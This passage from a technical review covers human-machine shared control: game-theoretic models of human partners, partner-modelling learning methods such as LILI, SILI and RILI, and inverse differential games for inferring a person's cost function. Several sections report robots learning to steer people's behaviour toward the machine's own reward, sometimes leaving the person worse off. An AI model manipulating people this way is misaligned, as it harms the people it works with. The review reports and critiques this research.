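Here $\bar{J}_i(a)$ is player $i$'s expected cost of action $a$, given the partner's equally noisy behaviour. The *prior* $p_{i,0}$ describes what the player would do before learning anything about the costs, and $\beta_i$ measures precision. At $\beta_i = 0$ the player follows the prior, and as $\beta_i$ grows its behaviour approaches a best response.

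Unlike the Nash equilibrium, this predicts that players defect more often when defecting saves more stiffness. Suppose a player with no initial preference defects in 70 per cent of trials when defecting saves 3 units of stiffness. With the same precision, that player should defect in 84 per cent of trials when it saves 6 units and in 57 per cent when it saves 1. A perfect optimiser would defect every time in all three cases.

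Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, tested this with three spring-based versions of the prisoner's dilemma. All three had the same Nash equilibrium and the same payoffs for player 2, but player 1 had more to lose by leaving the equilibrium in one version and less in another. Player 1 defected more often when there was more to lose, while player 2's behaviour stayed the same. The model fit the data better when its prior was based on the players' positions at the start of each set than when it treated all positions as equally likely.

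This is better evidence against exact Nash behaviour than a failure to reach the corner, because the model predicted the direction of the change. The source of the noise is still unclear, because each set lasted only 40 trials and a simulated Q-learner with the same settings in all three games showed the same shift. In shared control, people are likely to be least predictable when mistakes have the smallest consequences for them. For example, a driver's actions should vary more on a wide, empty road than when passing a barrier.

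### Seeing the partner, or only feeling the force

*Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies* (Chackochan and Sanguineti, 2019) describes a task in which it mattered whether players could work out what their partners were doing, which the spring games did not require. A virtual spring connected the hands of two players, who moved from the same start to the same target 10 centimetres away. Each also had to pass through a *via-point* that only they could see. Player 1's was below the straight line from start to target and early in the movement, and player 2's was above the line and late. The players were told to keep the force between their hands low, and each player's score combined the distance from their own via-point with the distance between the hands.

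Fifteen pairs took part, in three groups of five. The first group only felt the force, the second also saw it as an arrow on the screen, and the third felt it and saw the partner's cursor. The researchers calculated two policies for comparison. At the Nash equilibrium, both players follow nearly the same path through both via-points at about the same time. Under a *no-partner* policy, each player plans as if alone and treats the partner's input as noise, so each leads at their own via-point and is pulled along at the partner's.

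All three groups learned to reduce the force and pass closer to the partner's via-point. Pairs who could see each other's cursors ended up closest to the Nash equilibrium. Pairs who could only feel the force behaved more like the no-partner model and kept their leader and follower roles until the end of training. With five pairs in each group, the difference in roles was statistically significant only at the second via-point.

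When the researchers asked afterwards what the partner had been doing, the players gave no consistent answer. A simulation suggests they may not have needed to know. In *fictitious play*, players predict the partner's next action from past actions and choose their best response to it, without considering the partner's goal. A simplified version that used only the previous trial reproduced the main differences between the groups.

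The near-Nash behaviour is not evidence of selfishness, because both players had a reason to keep the force low. Chackochan and Sanguineti note that the cooperative and self-interested solutions look the same in this task. The effect of information is more useful to a designer, because a driver who can only feel an assistant through the wheel is in much the same position as the first group and may plan as if the assistant were not there.

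However, more information doesn't always help. In De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024), *Computational joint action*, 18 new pairs did the same task with the via-points directly above and below the middle of the path. Going through the upper point first was as good as going through the lower one first, so the task had two equivalent Nash equilibria. After 204 joint movements, only 16 of the 36 players had learned to pass close to their partner's via-point. Some pairs settled on one order. Others kept switching without agreeing, or ignored each other and put up with the extra force. Showing the force as an arrow made no significant difference.

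The researchers estimated that players who learned gave more weight to new evidence about their partner, while the others kept their initial expectations. Having more than one possible equilibrium is therefore a real problem for people, even when neither equilibrium favours one partner over the other.

### When people help at their own expense

People are much less selfish in the verbal prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperate almost half the time, according to Braun and colleagues. One likely reason is that players of the spring game could not feel their partner's spring and did not know they were making it stiffer.

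The sliding scale between cooperating and defecting may also matter. If both players are defecting fully and one moves a tenth of the way towards cooperating, that player's spring becomes 0.3 units stiffer. If both move, each player's spring becomes only 0.4 units less stiff, out of 7. In their comparison of learning models, Lindig-León and colleagues assumed that players misjudge force by about a tenth of the maximum, or 1 unit, so neither player would easily notice the benefit of a small mutual concession.

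*Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* (2026) reports how people act when they can see what their partner needs. In each of two experiments, 24 pairs moved a shared cursor that stayed midway between their hands. Both players could see both targets, but they were told that each player's success depended only on their own target. In the key condition, a player's own target was 20 centimetres wide and the partner's was about 1 centimetre wide. On some trials, the cursor or the targets jumped 3 centimetres to the side. Players concerned only with their own success had no reason to correct for this, because the cursor was still heading for their wide target.

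They corrected anyway. Between 180 and 230 milliseconds after the jump, too early for a voluntary reaction, they pushed sideways harder than when both targets were wide. Of four models, the best match was one in which players anticipate the partner's policy and minimise

$$J_1 + 0.5\,J_2$$

The researchers fixed the weight of 0.5 in advance and compared it only with 0 and 1, so the experiments support the idea that people have some concern for their partner but don't measure how much. In the second experiment, one of the model's predictions held for later responses but not for the earliest ones.

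Other tasks give similar results. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, partners with a shared goal moved an object one after the other, and the first to move tended to choose the shortest total path even when this made their own part longer. In *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making* (Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), 58 pairs collected targets on a transparent screen while facing each other. A player could collect a target alone for 7 cents, or the two could collect it together and split the 7 cents unevenly. Some pairs cooperated, some competed and some did both. In many pairs, a player gave up money they could have won by competing.

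Unlike the 2009 players, these players were not joined by a spring and could see what their partner was trying to do, and some sat face to face or had a common goal. The comparison therefore can't show which difference made people more considerate. For a cleaner test, Braun and colleagues proposed repeating the spring game while showing players the force on their partner and explaining that they affect it.

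### Modelling a person as a cost minimiser

When a person feels only their own effort and knows little about the partner, a reasonable first model is that they minimise their own cost, with noise and a tendency to repeat their last action. The model should not assume that they anticipate the partner well. If they can see what the partner is trying to do, the model probably needs a term for the partner's cost.

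That term can have a large effect. If each partner in the two-target example gives the other's cost half the weight of their own, the equilibrium pushes shrink to 1.387 and −0.613, and both costs fall to less than half of their Nash values. But the object moves by only 0.012, so a machine that measured only its position could easily fail to distinguish a selfish partner from a considerate one.

We also need to know which cost function people minimise. In the spring games, the experimenters built it into the robot and asked people to make the task easy. Drivers may care about comfort, safety, speed and being in charge, but the weight they give to each is unknown. An engineer who chooses the weights to fit a driver's steering can describe almost any steering as optimal, so the engineer has to test the model on situations not used to fit it.

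Finally, all these partners were human. People may spare another person some effort, but they have no obvious reason to do the same for an electric motor. Someone who helps a human partner without thinking might give no weight to a machine's cost function.

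## Learning to predict what the partner will do

A *partner model* is a machine's learned prediction of what its partner will do in each situation. The simplest kind predicts the partner's actions without modelling the reasons for them. For example, a driving assistant can learn how hard its driver turns the wheel at each distance from the lane centre without learning which path the driver prefers. This kind of model avoids the harder problem of inferring the driver's cost function, and it can capture habits and mistakes that no sensible cost function would explain.

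In the two-target example, with the person as partner 1 and the machine as partner 2, the benefit depends on what the model predicts. If the machine predicts the person's next push as a single number and plays its best response, the two still escalate to the Nash equilibrium, even when the predictions are perfect. But if the machine learns how the person's push varies with the object's position, it can predict that pulling harder will make the person push harder. Its best choice is then the gentler pull of a Stackelberg leader, which leaves both partners better off.

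This works only while the person keeps responding as the machine recorded. The person's responses may well change, possibly because of the machine's own behaviour.

### Practising against a copy of the partner

In the partner approximating learners that Köpf and colleagues designed, the machine repeats five steps while the real system runs:

1. **Record.** Twenty times a second, it stores the current state and the partner's input. It keeps only the last 100 seconds, or 2,000 pairs.
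2. **Fit.** It trains a small neural network, $\hat\pi_p$, to predict the partner's input from the state. Each round of training uses a tenth of the stored pairs.
3. **Practise.** It puts this network into a simulator as a stand-in for the partner and improves its own policy there through reinforcement learning.
4. **Transfer.** It uses the improved policy on the real system.
5. **Repeat.** The partner may have changed in the meantime, so the machine goes back to recording.

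In the simulator, the next state is

$$\hat x_{k+1} = f\big(\hat x_k,\; u_{m,k},\; \hat\pi_p(\hat x_k)\big)$$

This is the equation for shared control with the network's prediction in place of the human input. A learner inside the simulator can treat the partner as part of the environment, so an ordinary single-learner algorithm can train it. The researchers used DDPG, the algorithm that MADDPG extends to several learners. Only the network needs real data. With the researchers' settings, the machine practised a simulated ten-second episode after every tenth of a second of real time, so it got about a hundred times as much practice as it could have got on the real system.

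The test system was a simulated pendulum with two motors, one for each partner. When the pendulum is horizontal, gravity accelerates it at 15 radians per second squared and the motors together can accelerate it at only 10, so they have to swing it back and forth to get it upright. Another algorithm took the place of the human partner, and a second simulation took the place of the real pendulum.

At first both partners had the same goal, to hold the pendulum upright with little effort. Two independent learners, which practised only on the "real" pendulum, first got it upright after about 1,220 seconds and then kept dropping it. Two learners with simulators and partner models got it upright after about 70 seconds and held it more steadily. Each time comes from a single run near the median of ten. A person could easily supply 70 seconds of data, but without the simulators and partner models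 they would face about 20 minutes of failed attempts.

Over the first 300 seconds, the independent learners' average reward per second was −1,104. Learners with a simulator but no partner model averaged −61.8, and the full method averaged −36.79, so most of the improvement came from the simulator. The independent learners were also an easy baseline to beat, because under the reward formula a pendulum hanging down with both motors idle would score about −197 per second.

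Comparing the two kinds of learner that had simulators is more informative. In that comparison, the partner model cut the penalty by 40 per cent. Learners without the partner model could swing the pendulum up but couldn't keep it upright. Each had practised balancing it alone, so their combined corrections were probably too large.

Köpf and colleagues then gave the partners different goals. The machine's best position for the pendulum was about 0.3 radians (17 degrees) from vertical, on either side. The partner wanted the same angle, but only on one side. In the run they show, the pair first held the pendulum upright, which was neither partner's best position. The pendulum tipped over after about 130 seconds, and the pair settled on the partner's side.

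To check that this was not luck, the researchers compared the machine's estimates of future reward for the two sides. The estimate was −39.83 for the side the partner preferred and −47.55 for the other. Without a partner model, the estimates were nearly equal, at −34.69 and −35.52. The machine's reward function did not include the partner's wishes. The machine learned to favour one side because the partner resisted on the other. The estimates without a partner model were also too high, because that simulator did not include the resistance.

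This conflict is very mild because the partner's favourite position was also one of the machine's two favourites, so the machine gave up nothing by agreeing. In the two-target example, no position suits both partners. The machine can use a partner model there to predict how the person will respond, but not to work out what a fair compromise would be.

The method's main weakness with a reactive partner is that the simulated partner never learns. Suppose a driver gives way whenever the machine tugs at the wheel. The simulated driver will give way however often this happens, so the machine may learn to tug more. But the real driver may start to grip harder, or switch the machine off. The machine's predictions will reflect a firmer grip only gradually, because twenty seconds after a sudden change, four-fifths of its stored data still describe the old behaviour. A shorter memory would help, but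 would leave fewer examples of unusual situations.

Both partners were learning in the experiment, so the method can work with at least one kind of changing partner. But that partner learned by the same method and at the same pace as the machine, and a person might differ in both.

### Choosing among ready-made partners

A machine can start with a few models of possible partners and work out which one the person resembles, instead of fitting a network from scratch. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues build these models from *level-k* reasoning, the idea that people think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other.

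In the first human policy in the bank, the human ignores the robot and plans as if alone. The first robot policy is the best response to that human policy, the second human policy is the best response to that robot policy, and so on, up to five policies for each partner. The researchers compute all of them before the task starts, using adaptive dynamic programming, a method related to reinforcement learning that approximates the future cost of each state.

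The alternating best responses in the two-target example form a bank of this kind. The person's first push is level 1, their second is level 2, and later pushes continue towards the Nash push.

During the task, the machine simulates what each human policy would have done over the last fraction of a second and compares the results with what happened. For policy $j$, the error $\rho_j$ is the gap between the predicted and measured states, added up over the interval. The machine keeps a running total and turns the totals into probabilities:

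$$R_j \leftarrow \lambda R_j + \rho_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-\beta R_j}}{\sum_q e^{-\beta R_q}}$$

A policy with a smaller total error gets a higher probability, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the probabilities change with the error. A *forgetting factor* $\lambda$ below 1 makes old errors count for less. The machine needs to measure only the state, not the person's input, because its own input and the physics are known.

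Suppose that the person in the two-target example pushes by 1.2 in every round, with $\beta = 1.2$ and $\lambda = 1$. The probabilities start at 20 per cent each and change as follows:

| Level | Predicted push | Error per round | Probability after 1 round | Probability after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.291 | 19% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.165 | 0.035 | 26% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.376 | 0.176 | 22% | 15% |
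| 4 | 1.550 | 0.350 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.694 | 0.494 | 15% | under 1% |

The machine could now use the stored reply to level 2, or average all five stored replies according to their probabilities. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues do neither. Their robot looks for the single input that gives the lowest expected cost across all the human policies:

$$\min_{u_m} \sum_j p_j \Big[\, T\, r(x, u_h^j, u_m) + V(x_j^{+}) \Big]$$

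Here $T$ is the length of the next interval, $r$ is the running cost, $u_h^j$ is the input that policy $j$ predicts, and $V(x_j^{+})$ is the estimated future cost of the state that would follow.

In the version they tested, the machine's response depends only on the average of the predicted human inputs. In the table's example, the average after ten rounds is 1.195 and the response is −0.541. Because only the average matters, the machine acts as if a person who is equally likely to steer hard left or hard right will do nothing.

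The researchers ran two simulations, again without people. In one, the human and robot had to bring a system with four state variables to rest. Within 8 seconds, the robot's estimate of the human's mix of levels became much more accurate. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual mix, which would be zero if the two were identical, fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042.

The robot's total cost was 112, compared with 188 when it used the reply to the most likely level and 155 when it averaged the stored replies. The total was lower because the robot's own effort fell by more than three-quarters. The human's effort was 4 per cent higher than with the first alternative and 8 per cent higher than with the second. These comparisons used one starting state.

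In the other task, the simulated human and the robot moved a two-jointed arm, the human by pushing its tip and the robot by driving its joints. Estimating the human's level was harder here. After a minute, the robot estimated a 36 per cent probability that the human was acting at level 3, when the true probability was 83 per cent. The robot's cost was 11, while the two alternatives had costs of about 977,000 and 221,000. Differences that large mainly show that the alternatives worked very badly on this system.

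The human and robot share one cost function, and the robot knows the human's fixed goal, so the results can't show how the method would handle a person with a different goal.

The experiments also did not test a person who reacts to being modelled. The simulated human picked a level at random for each interval, with fixed probabilities, and all the levels came from the robot's own bank. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1, so old observations counted as much as new ones. In the two-target example, if the person behaved at level 2 for 100 rounds and then switched to level 5, the machine would need another 100 rounds just to assign the two levels equal probability. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it would need only seven, but its estimate would never become much more certain than it was after about ten rounds.

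A person who adapts can also start to behave unlike any policy in the bank. If the machine responds to a push of about 1.2 by pulling back 0.541, the person's best response is to push by 1.401, which looks like level 3. The machine then pulls harder, and the person moves up through the levels. Once the machine's estimate settles on level 5, it pulls by 0.995 and the person pushes by 1.813, which no policy in the bank predicts.

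The escalation ends there because the machine has no stronger candidate to respond to. Both partners end up with lower costs (0.362 and 0.147) than at the Nash equilibrium, for the same reason that they do when the machine's torque is capped. But the machine's predictions stay wrong permanently, and the error can't be detected from its probabilities because they always add up to 1.

### Partners who change between encounters

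People also change their behavior from one encounter to the next in response to what the machine did last time. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of an autonomous car that slows down for no apparent reason in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*. The driver behind slows down too, but drives around the car the next time they meet. The researchers assume that the partner follows one hidden, or *latent*, strategy throughout an encounter, then chooses the next one based on what happened.

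Their method, LILI (learning and influencing latent intent), has three parts:

- An *encoder* network reduces the machine's states, actions and rewards in the last encounter to eight numbers.
- A *decoder* network uses those eight numbers to help predict the states and rewards of the next encounter.
- The machine's policy takes the eight numbers as an extra input.

Nobody has to label the partner's strategies, because the eight numbers can improve the decoder's predictions only if they contain information about what the partner will do next. Unlike LOLA, the method doesn't need the partner's policy parameters or rewards.

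The policy maximises reward over many encounters, so the machine can accept a worse result now if that leads the partner to a strategy that suits the machine better later. In one simulation, a hidden target moved one way around a circle if the learner finished inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. The learner learned to trap the target near the learner's starting point by stopping short or overshooting.

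The main test was air hockey between two robot arms. The shooter aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the other robot had last blocked. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18 per cent of shots. A blocker trained with standard reinforcement learning learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44 per cent, while one trained with LILI stopped 91 per cent. The blocker earned double the reward for blocking shots on the left, and LILI got the shooter to aim there 41 per cent of the time. The maximum was 50 per cent, because the shooter never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

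One expert human then took 40 shots at each of two trained blockers, following the robot shooter's rule. The blocker trained with standard reinforcement learning stopped 18 shots, and the one trained with LILI stopped 29. The researchers used a version of LILI that predicted the shooter but did not try to influence the next shot, so the test did not measure whether LILI can influence people. They had planned a larger study, but pandemic restrictions delayed their access to the laboratory, and the learned policy proved too brittle. LILI had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which often failed when people's shots were imperfect.

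A partner with a longer memory is much harder to model. In the circle task, where scores closer to zero are better, LILI scored −0.72 when the target reacted only to the last encounter, −1.74 when it reacted to the last five and −4.49 when it reacted to the last eleven. Standard reinforcement learning, which does not model the target, scored −5.16. Xie and colleagues expect people to react mostly to recent encounters. That seems reasonable for air hockey, but less so for a driver who has lost trust in an assistant over several weeks.

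### Making the partner easier to predict

A machine can also try to stop its partner from changing. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, add a reward for this to LILI and call the result SILI. The machine maximises

$$(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z_j, z_{j-1})$$

where $z_j$ is the partner's estimated strategy in encounter $j$, $d$ is the distance between two strategies, and $\beta$ is now the weight on stability. In most of their tasks, $d$ is simply 1 if the strategy has changed and 0 if it hasn't.

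SILI did better than LILI across seven simulated tasks. In a driving task, if the learner moved to the left early enough, the other car kept to the right next time. Otherwise, it blocked whichever lane the learner had last used to pass. Only SILI learned to use this rule and avoid every collision.

A machine can't always stabilise its partner's strategy. The air hockey shooter changes its aim after every shot, so no blocker could hold it to one strategy. Stabilising can also be a bad idea, because the strategy that is easiest to hold in place may not be the best one for the task. When the partner is a person, the extra reward encourages the machine to make them predictable, whether or not the habit suits them. Wang and colleagues did not test SILI with people.

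*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) handles partners who react in different ways. Its encoder uses the last four encounters instead of one, so the robot can identify which kind of partner it has. In training, the partner's way of reacting had a 1 per cent chance of changing without warning after each encounter. Learning from scratch with a new partner could take thousands of encounters, so the robot keeps the movements it has already learned and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then picks the stored movement with the highest predicted reward.

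This method did work with people. Eighteen participants each built 35 towers from four coloured blocks that a robot arm pushed towards them. Only the robot had a target tower, and it could influence the result only by pushing some blocks closer to the person than others. RILI learned to get the target tower, even from people who built from the ends inwards, a pattern missing from its training. SILI's results kept fluctuating. It often left all the blocks at about the same distance, and people then built towers more or less at random.

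However, the researchers had told the participants which order to build in so that their orders would differ. The participants also had no favourite tower, so they had no reason to resist. The study shows that a robot can learn how a person responds within 35 short encounters, but not that it can do so when their goals differ.

### Learning influence from recordings of people

All these methods learn by trial and error with simulated or robotic partners, which may not act like people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) instead uses recordings of people playing with each other. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of data. To keep the policy close to what the data can support, the algorithm lowers its value estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain.

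The task was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 25 games of 1,200 time steps. The algorithm learned to leave a plate beside its partner, who then stopped fetching ingredients and served the soup. None of the recorded games contained this whole sequence, but the algorithm combined parts of it from different games. In one, a player put down a plate after picking it up by mistake, and in another, a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby.

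In a second experiment, tomato soup was worth twice as much as other soups. Here the machine also estimated its partner's strategy, using a network that reduced the last four observed states to eight numbers and was trained to predict the partner's next move. The machine learned to block the way to the onions, but only while its partner seemed to be heading for them.

The researchers tested each method with the same ten people, in 30 games of 400 time steps per kitchen layout. Their methods earned more than a policy that imitated the recorded players, and policies that estimated the partner's strategy earned more than those given only a record of recent states. The researchers then paired the machines with a scripted partner that always picked onions. All the methods did about equally well with this partner, so the advantage with people came from influencing what those people did rather than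 from better cooking.

The conflict was again limited, because the machine knew which soups were worth more and steering people towards tomatoes raised the shared score. Hong and colleagues warn that the ability to steer people does harm when the machine has the wrong objective.

### When influence wears off

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of influence tends not to last. In studies with a drone, a robot arm and a simulated car, existing methods changed people's behaviour in the first few encounters, but participants then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A driver who at first slows down for a merging car may later speed up to keep it out.

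They attribute this to each method treating something about the person as fixed. Some methods assume people always respond to an action in the same way. Methods like LILI let the response change but assume the rule behind the change stays the same. A person who notices that the robot is taking advantage of the rule can change the rule too.

Sagheb and colleagues have the robot keep several possible models of how the person adapts and update their probabilities during the interaction. The robot chooses actions for their effect on both the person's next response and their later behaviour. In studies with 11 people and a drone and 20 people in a driving simulator, the robot maintained its influence over more than 25 encounters better than it did with earlier methods. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) applies a similar approach to repeated lane changes. It separately estimates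 the driver's current strategy, which changes quickly, and the driver's belief about the robot, which changes slowly.

These methods still need work before they can be used for shared control. The partners in these studies mostly moved separate cars or took turns with blocks, whereas partners who share a steering wheel exert forces on each other continuously. A lane-keeping assistant could perhaps treat each bend as an encounter. It would also need a different measure of success, because Sagheb and colleagues count a change in a person's behaviour as influence only if it raises the robot's reward. By that measure, a robot can be very influential while making the person worse off.

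A model of behaviour alone can't detect this or distinguish a new tactic from a new goal, because it contains nothing about what the person wants. If a driver starts to resist the assistant in bends, they may have decided to take a different line, or they may want the same line and have learned that it takes more force. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, attach a goal to every policy in their bank, so that each observed action changes the robot's estimate of what the person is trying to do, but they have to assume that the person keeps the same goal throughout the interaction.

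## Inferring what the partner wants

A machine needs an estimate of its partner's goal, usually a cost function, to tell a new tactic from a new goal. A behaviour model describes how a driver steered with one assistant, so it may become inaccurate when an engineer changes the assistant. The driver's cost function probably stays the same, so the machine can use it to predict how the driver will respond to the new assistant before anyone has driven with it. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) describes a similar benefit when the physical system changes, noting that engineers typically use the costs they have identified to control similar systems, such as other vehicle models.

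This works only if the machine has found the right cost function, and many different cost functions can explain the same behaviour.

### The linear-quadratic game

Most research on this problem uses a *differential game*, which the partners play continuously in time on a system described by differential equations. In the linear-quadratic version, the state changes in proportion to its current value and the inputs, and each partner's cost adds up squared deviations and squared effort:

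$$\dot x = Ax + B_h u_h + B_m u_m, \qquad J_i = \int_0^\infty \Big( x^\top Q_i\, x + \sum_j u_j^\top R_{ij}\, u_j \Big)\, dt$$

The matrix $Q_i$ holds the weights that partner $i$ gives to deviations, $R_{ii}$ the weight on its own effort, and $R_{ij}$ the weight on the other partner's effort. Each partner follows a policy of the form $u_i = -K_i x$, where the *gains* $K_i$ set how strongly it corrects each deviation. At a Nash equilibrium, the gains satisfy the *coupled Riccati equations*:

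$$0 = P_i F + F^\top P_i + Q_i + \sum_j K_j^\top R_{ij} K_j, \qquad K_i = R_{ii}^{-1} B_i^\top P_i$$

Here $F = A - B_h K_h - B_m K_m$ describes how the system moves when both partners act, and $x^\top P_i\, x$ is partner $i$'s remaining cost from state $x$. Because $F$ contains both partners' gains, neither partner's equation can be solved alone.

With one state variable, the equations are simple enough to solve by hand. Let $x$ be a car's sideways distance from a line that both partners want to follow, and let the inputs add up to its sideways speed, so $\dot x = u_h + u_m$. If each partner gives its own effort a weight of 1 and ignores the other's effort, the Riccati equations become

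$$k_h^2 + 2k_h k_m = q_h, \qquad k_m^2 + 2k_h k_m = q_m$$

If both partners give deviation a weight of 3, both gains are 1. If the machine is switched off, the same person's best gain is $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.73. The person steers differently in the two cases even though their goal is the same.

### Working backwards from behaviour

An *inverse game* is the problem of finding the cost functions that explain observed joint behaviour. The corresponding term in machine learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, where researchers look for a reward function instead. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Direct methods start with a guess at the costs, solve the game, compare the result with the recording and revise the guess. This is slow because each guess requires solving a whole game. Indirect methods put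 the recorded behaviour into the equilibrium conditions and solve for the costs. In the one-variable example, an observer who measures both gains as 1 can immediately calculate the weight in the person's cost function as $1 + 2 = 3$.

The simpler method of recording only the person and assuming they steer optimally for driving alone gives the wrong cost function. Without the machine, the equation is $k_h^2 = q_h$, so a gain of 1 implies a weight of 1 instead of 3. The person appears to care a third as much about staying on the line as they really do, because the machine was doing half the steering.

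The error matters when the machine changes:

| Prediction of the person's gain | Machine off | Machine's gain 1 (recorded) | Machine's gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost function (weight 3) | 1.73 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost function fitted as if the person were alone (weight 1) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The cost function fitted to the person alone does worse than the behaviour model, and it doesn't reproduce the recording when the machine is included again. If the system is unstable, the fitted weight can also have the wrong sign. For example, when the deviation grows by itself ($\dot x = x + u_h + u_m$) and both gains are 1, the person's true weight on the deviation is 1. The fit without the machine gives −1, which would mean that the person wanted to leave the line.

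Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this error by treating the other partner's policy as part of the physics. When they estimate one partner's cost, they replace the dynamics $f(x, u_h, u_m)$ with

$$f_h(x, u_h) = f\big(x,\, u_h,\, \pi_m(x)\big)$$

They then look for the weights that make the recorded motion most likely, assuming that the probability of a motion falls exponentially as its cost rises. This generally requires knowing or estimating the other partner's policy first. In shared control this is easy, because the other partner is the machine and its policy is a program the engineer can read.

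Physical constraints can cause a similar mistake. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, warn that an analyst who leaves these constraints out of the model may attribute part of the behaviour to preferences. For example, two people carrying a rigid bar stay the same distance apart because of the bar, not because they want to.

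### One behaviour, many goals

Even an observer who includes the machine may be unable to find a unique answer. In the two-target example, let partner 1 be the machine and partner 2 the person. The person's push of −1.619 at position 0.762 fits a target of 0.6 with an effort weight of 0.1, a target of 0.438 with a weight of 0.2, and in general any positive weight $w$ with the target

$$g = S + w\,u_2 = 0.762 - 1.619\,w$$

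The machine can't distinguish a person who wants the object slightly lower and pulls readily from one who wants it much lower but dislikes pulling.

The machine has to change its own push to learn more, because the pushes at the equilibrium stay the same however long it watches. If it reduces its push from 2.381 to 2, the person with a target of 0.6 pushes by −1.273 and the person with a target of 0.438 pushes by −1.302. If it stops pushing, they move the object to 0.545 and 0.365 respectively. Either change gives a second equation, which is enough to find both unknowns, but the estimates are much less sensitive to errors after the larger change. An error of 0.01 in the second position reading makes the estimated effort weight wrong by 29 per cent after the small change and by 5 per cent after the machine stops pushing.

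The data must vary enough to separate the unknowns, a requirement control engineers call *persistence of excitation*. *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, by Molloy, Inga and colleagues, derives conditions of this kind under which its methods find unique cost parameters. When a person is driving, the most informative experiment is for the assistant to stop helping, so getting more varied data means giving the driver less help.

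Some ties survive even this experiment. Suppose the person's true target is 0.6 but they give half a weight to the machine's cost, as people seemed to do for a visible human partner. Their best response is then

$$u_2 = 15\,(0.733 - S)$$

A selfish person with a target of 0.733 and an effort weight of 0.067 would push the same way at every position. A machine that assumes the person is selfish would therefore mistake consideration for a smaller difference between their targets. It could tell the two explanations apart only if it changed its own target and the person noticed.

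Inga and colleagues ran into a related problem when they simulated two players tilting a beam to control a ball. One player gave the ball's position a weight of 20 and the other a weight of 1. When the players minimised their combined cost, the method estimated a weight of about 10.1 for each, because the behaviour depended only on the sum. The observer also must know in advance whether the partners are cooperating or playing a Nash equilibrium, since the two assumptions lead to different methods.

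In the linear-quadratic game, the number of unknown weights grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose a model of steering has four state variables. The driver's policy then has four gains, while a general cost function has twelve weights: ten in $Q_h$, one for the driver's effort and one for the machine's. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the driver's behaviour, so only their ratios can be found, which leaves eleven unknowns. The gains give only four equations, too few to determine the ratios even if the gains are known perfectly.

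Several researchers therefore look for the *solution set*, the set of all cost functions that explain the behaviour, rather than a single cost function. *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) calls two games equivalent if they have the same equilibrium policies. Kumar and Reddy show that the set is convex, so any mixture of two explanations is also an explanation. They also show that it splits into a separate set for each partner. As a result, once the machine's own policy is in the equations, knowing its own cost function doesn't help it narrow down the person's. Constraints such as the rigid bar can make the set larger.

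The one-variable example shows what is at stake. Suppose the person may also dislike the machine's effort, for instance because they feel it as tugging, and gives it a weight of $s$. The equation becomes

$$k_h^2 + 2k_h k_m = q_h + s\,k_m^2$$

With both gains at 1, any combination with $q_h + s = 3$ fits. One person might care only about deviation ($q_h = 3$, $s = 0$), and another might mostly want the machine to do less ($q_h = 1$, $s = 2$). If the machine's gain doubles, the first person eases off, lowering their gain from 1 to 0.65. The second steers harder to leave the machine less to do, raising their gain to 1.61. The two cost functions fit the recording equally well but predict opposite responses to the change. The reason for estimating the goal was to predict such responses, so picking an arbitrary solution could be worse than having no estimate.

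Driving with a different assistant can distinguish between cost functions that explain the person's behavior equally well, because each new machine policy adds a new set of equations. More driving with the same assistant only measures the same gains more accurately. Engineers can also rule out some costs in advance, for example by assuming that the person doesn't care about the machine's effort, but then the result depends on whether that assumption is right. Other methods avoid the problem by adjusting the machine without inferring a cost function.

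### Noise in the recording and in the person

Real recordings are noisy, and people don't repeat a movement exactly. The 2025 method of Günther and colleagues handles random disturbances to the system by adding a noise term $L\,d\omega$ to the dynamics, where $L$ sets how strongly chance disturbs each state variable. In a linear-quadratic game, noise of this kind doesn't change the equilibrium policies, so the method can estimate the costs and the noise separately:

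1. **Find the policies.** It collects many recordings of the same task and fits each partner's gains at each moment by least squares.
2. **Find the costs.** It puts the gains into the Riccati equations. These are then linear in the unknown weights, so the method can write them as $M_i \theta_i = 0$, where $\theta_i$ lists all of partner $i$'s weights and $M_i$ contains only known numbers.
3. **Find the noise.** It subtracts the motion that the dynamics predict from the motion that occurred. The spread of what is left gives $L$.

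The method applies to tasks with a fixed end. The gains change as the end approaches, so each moment can supply a further equation.

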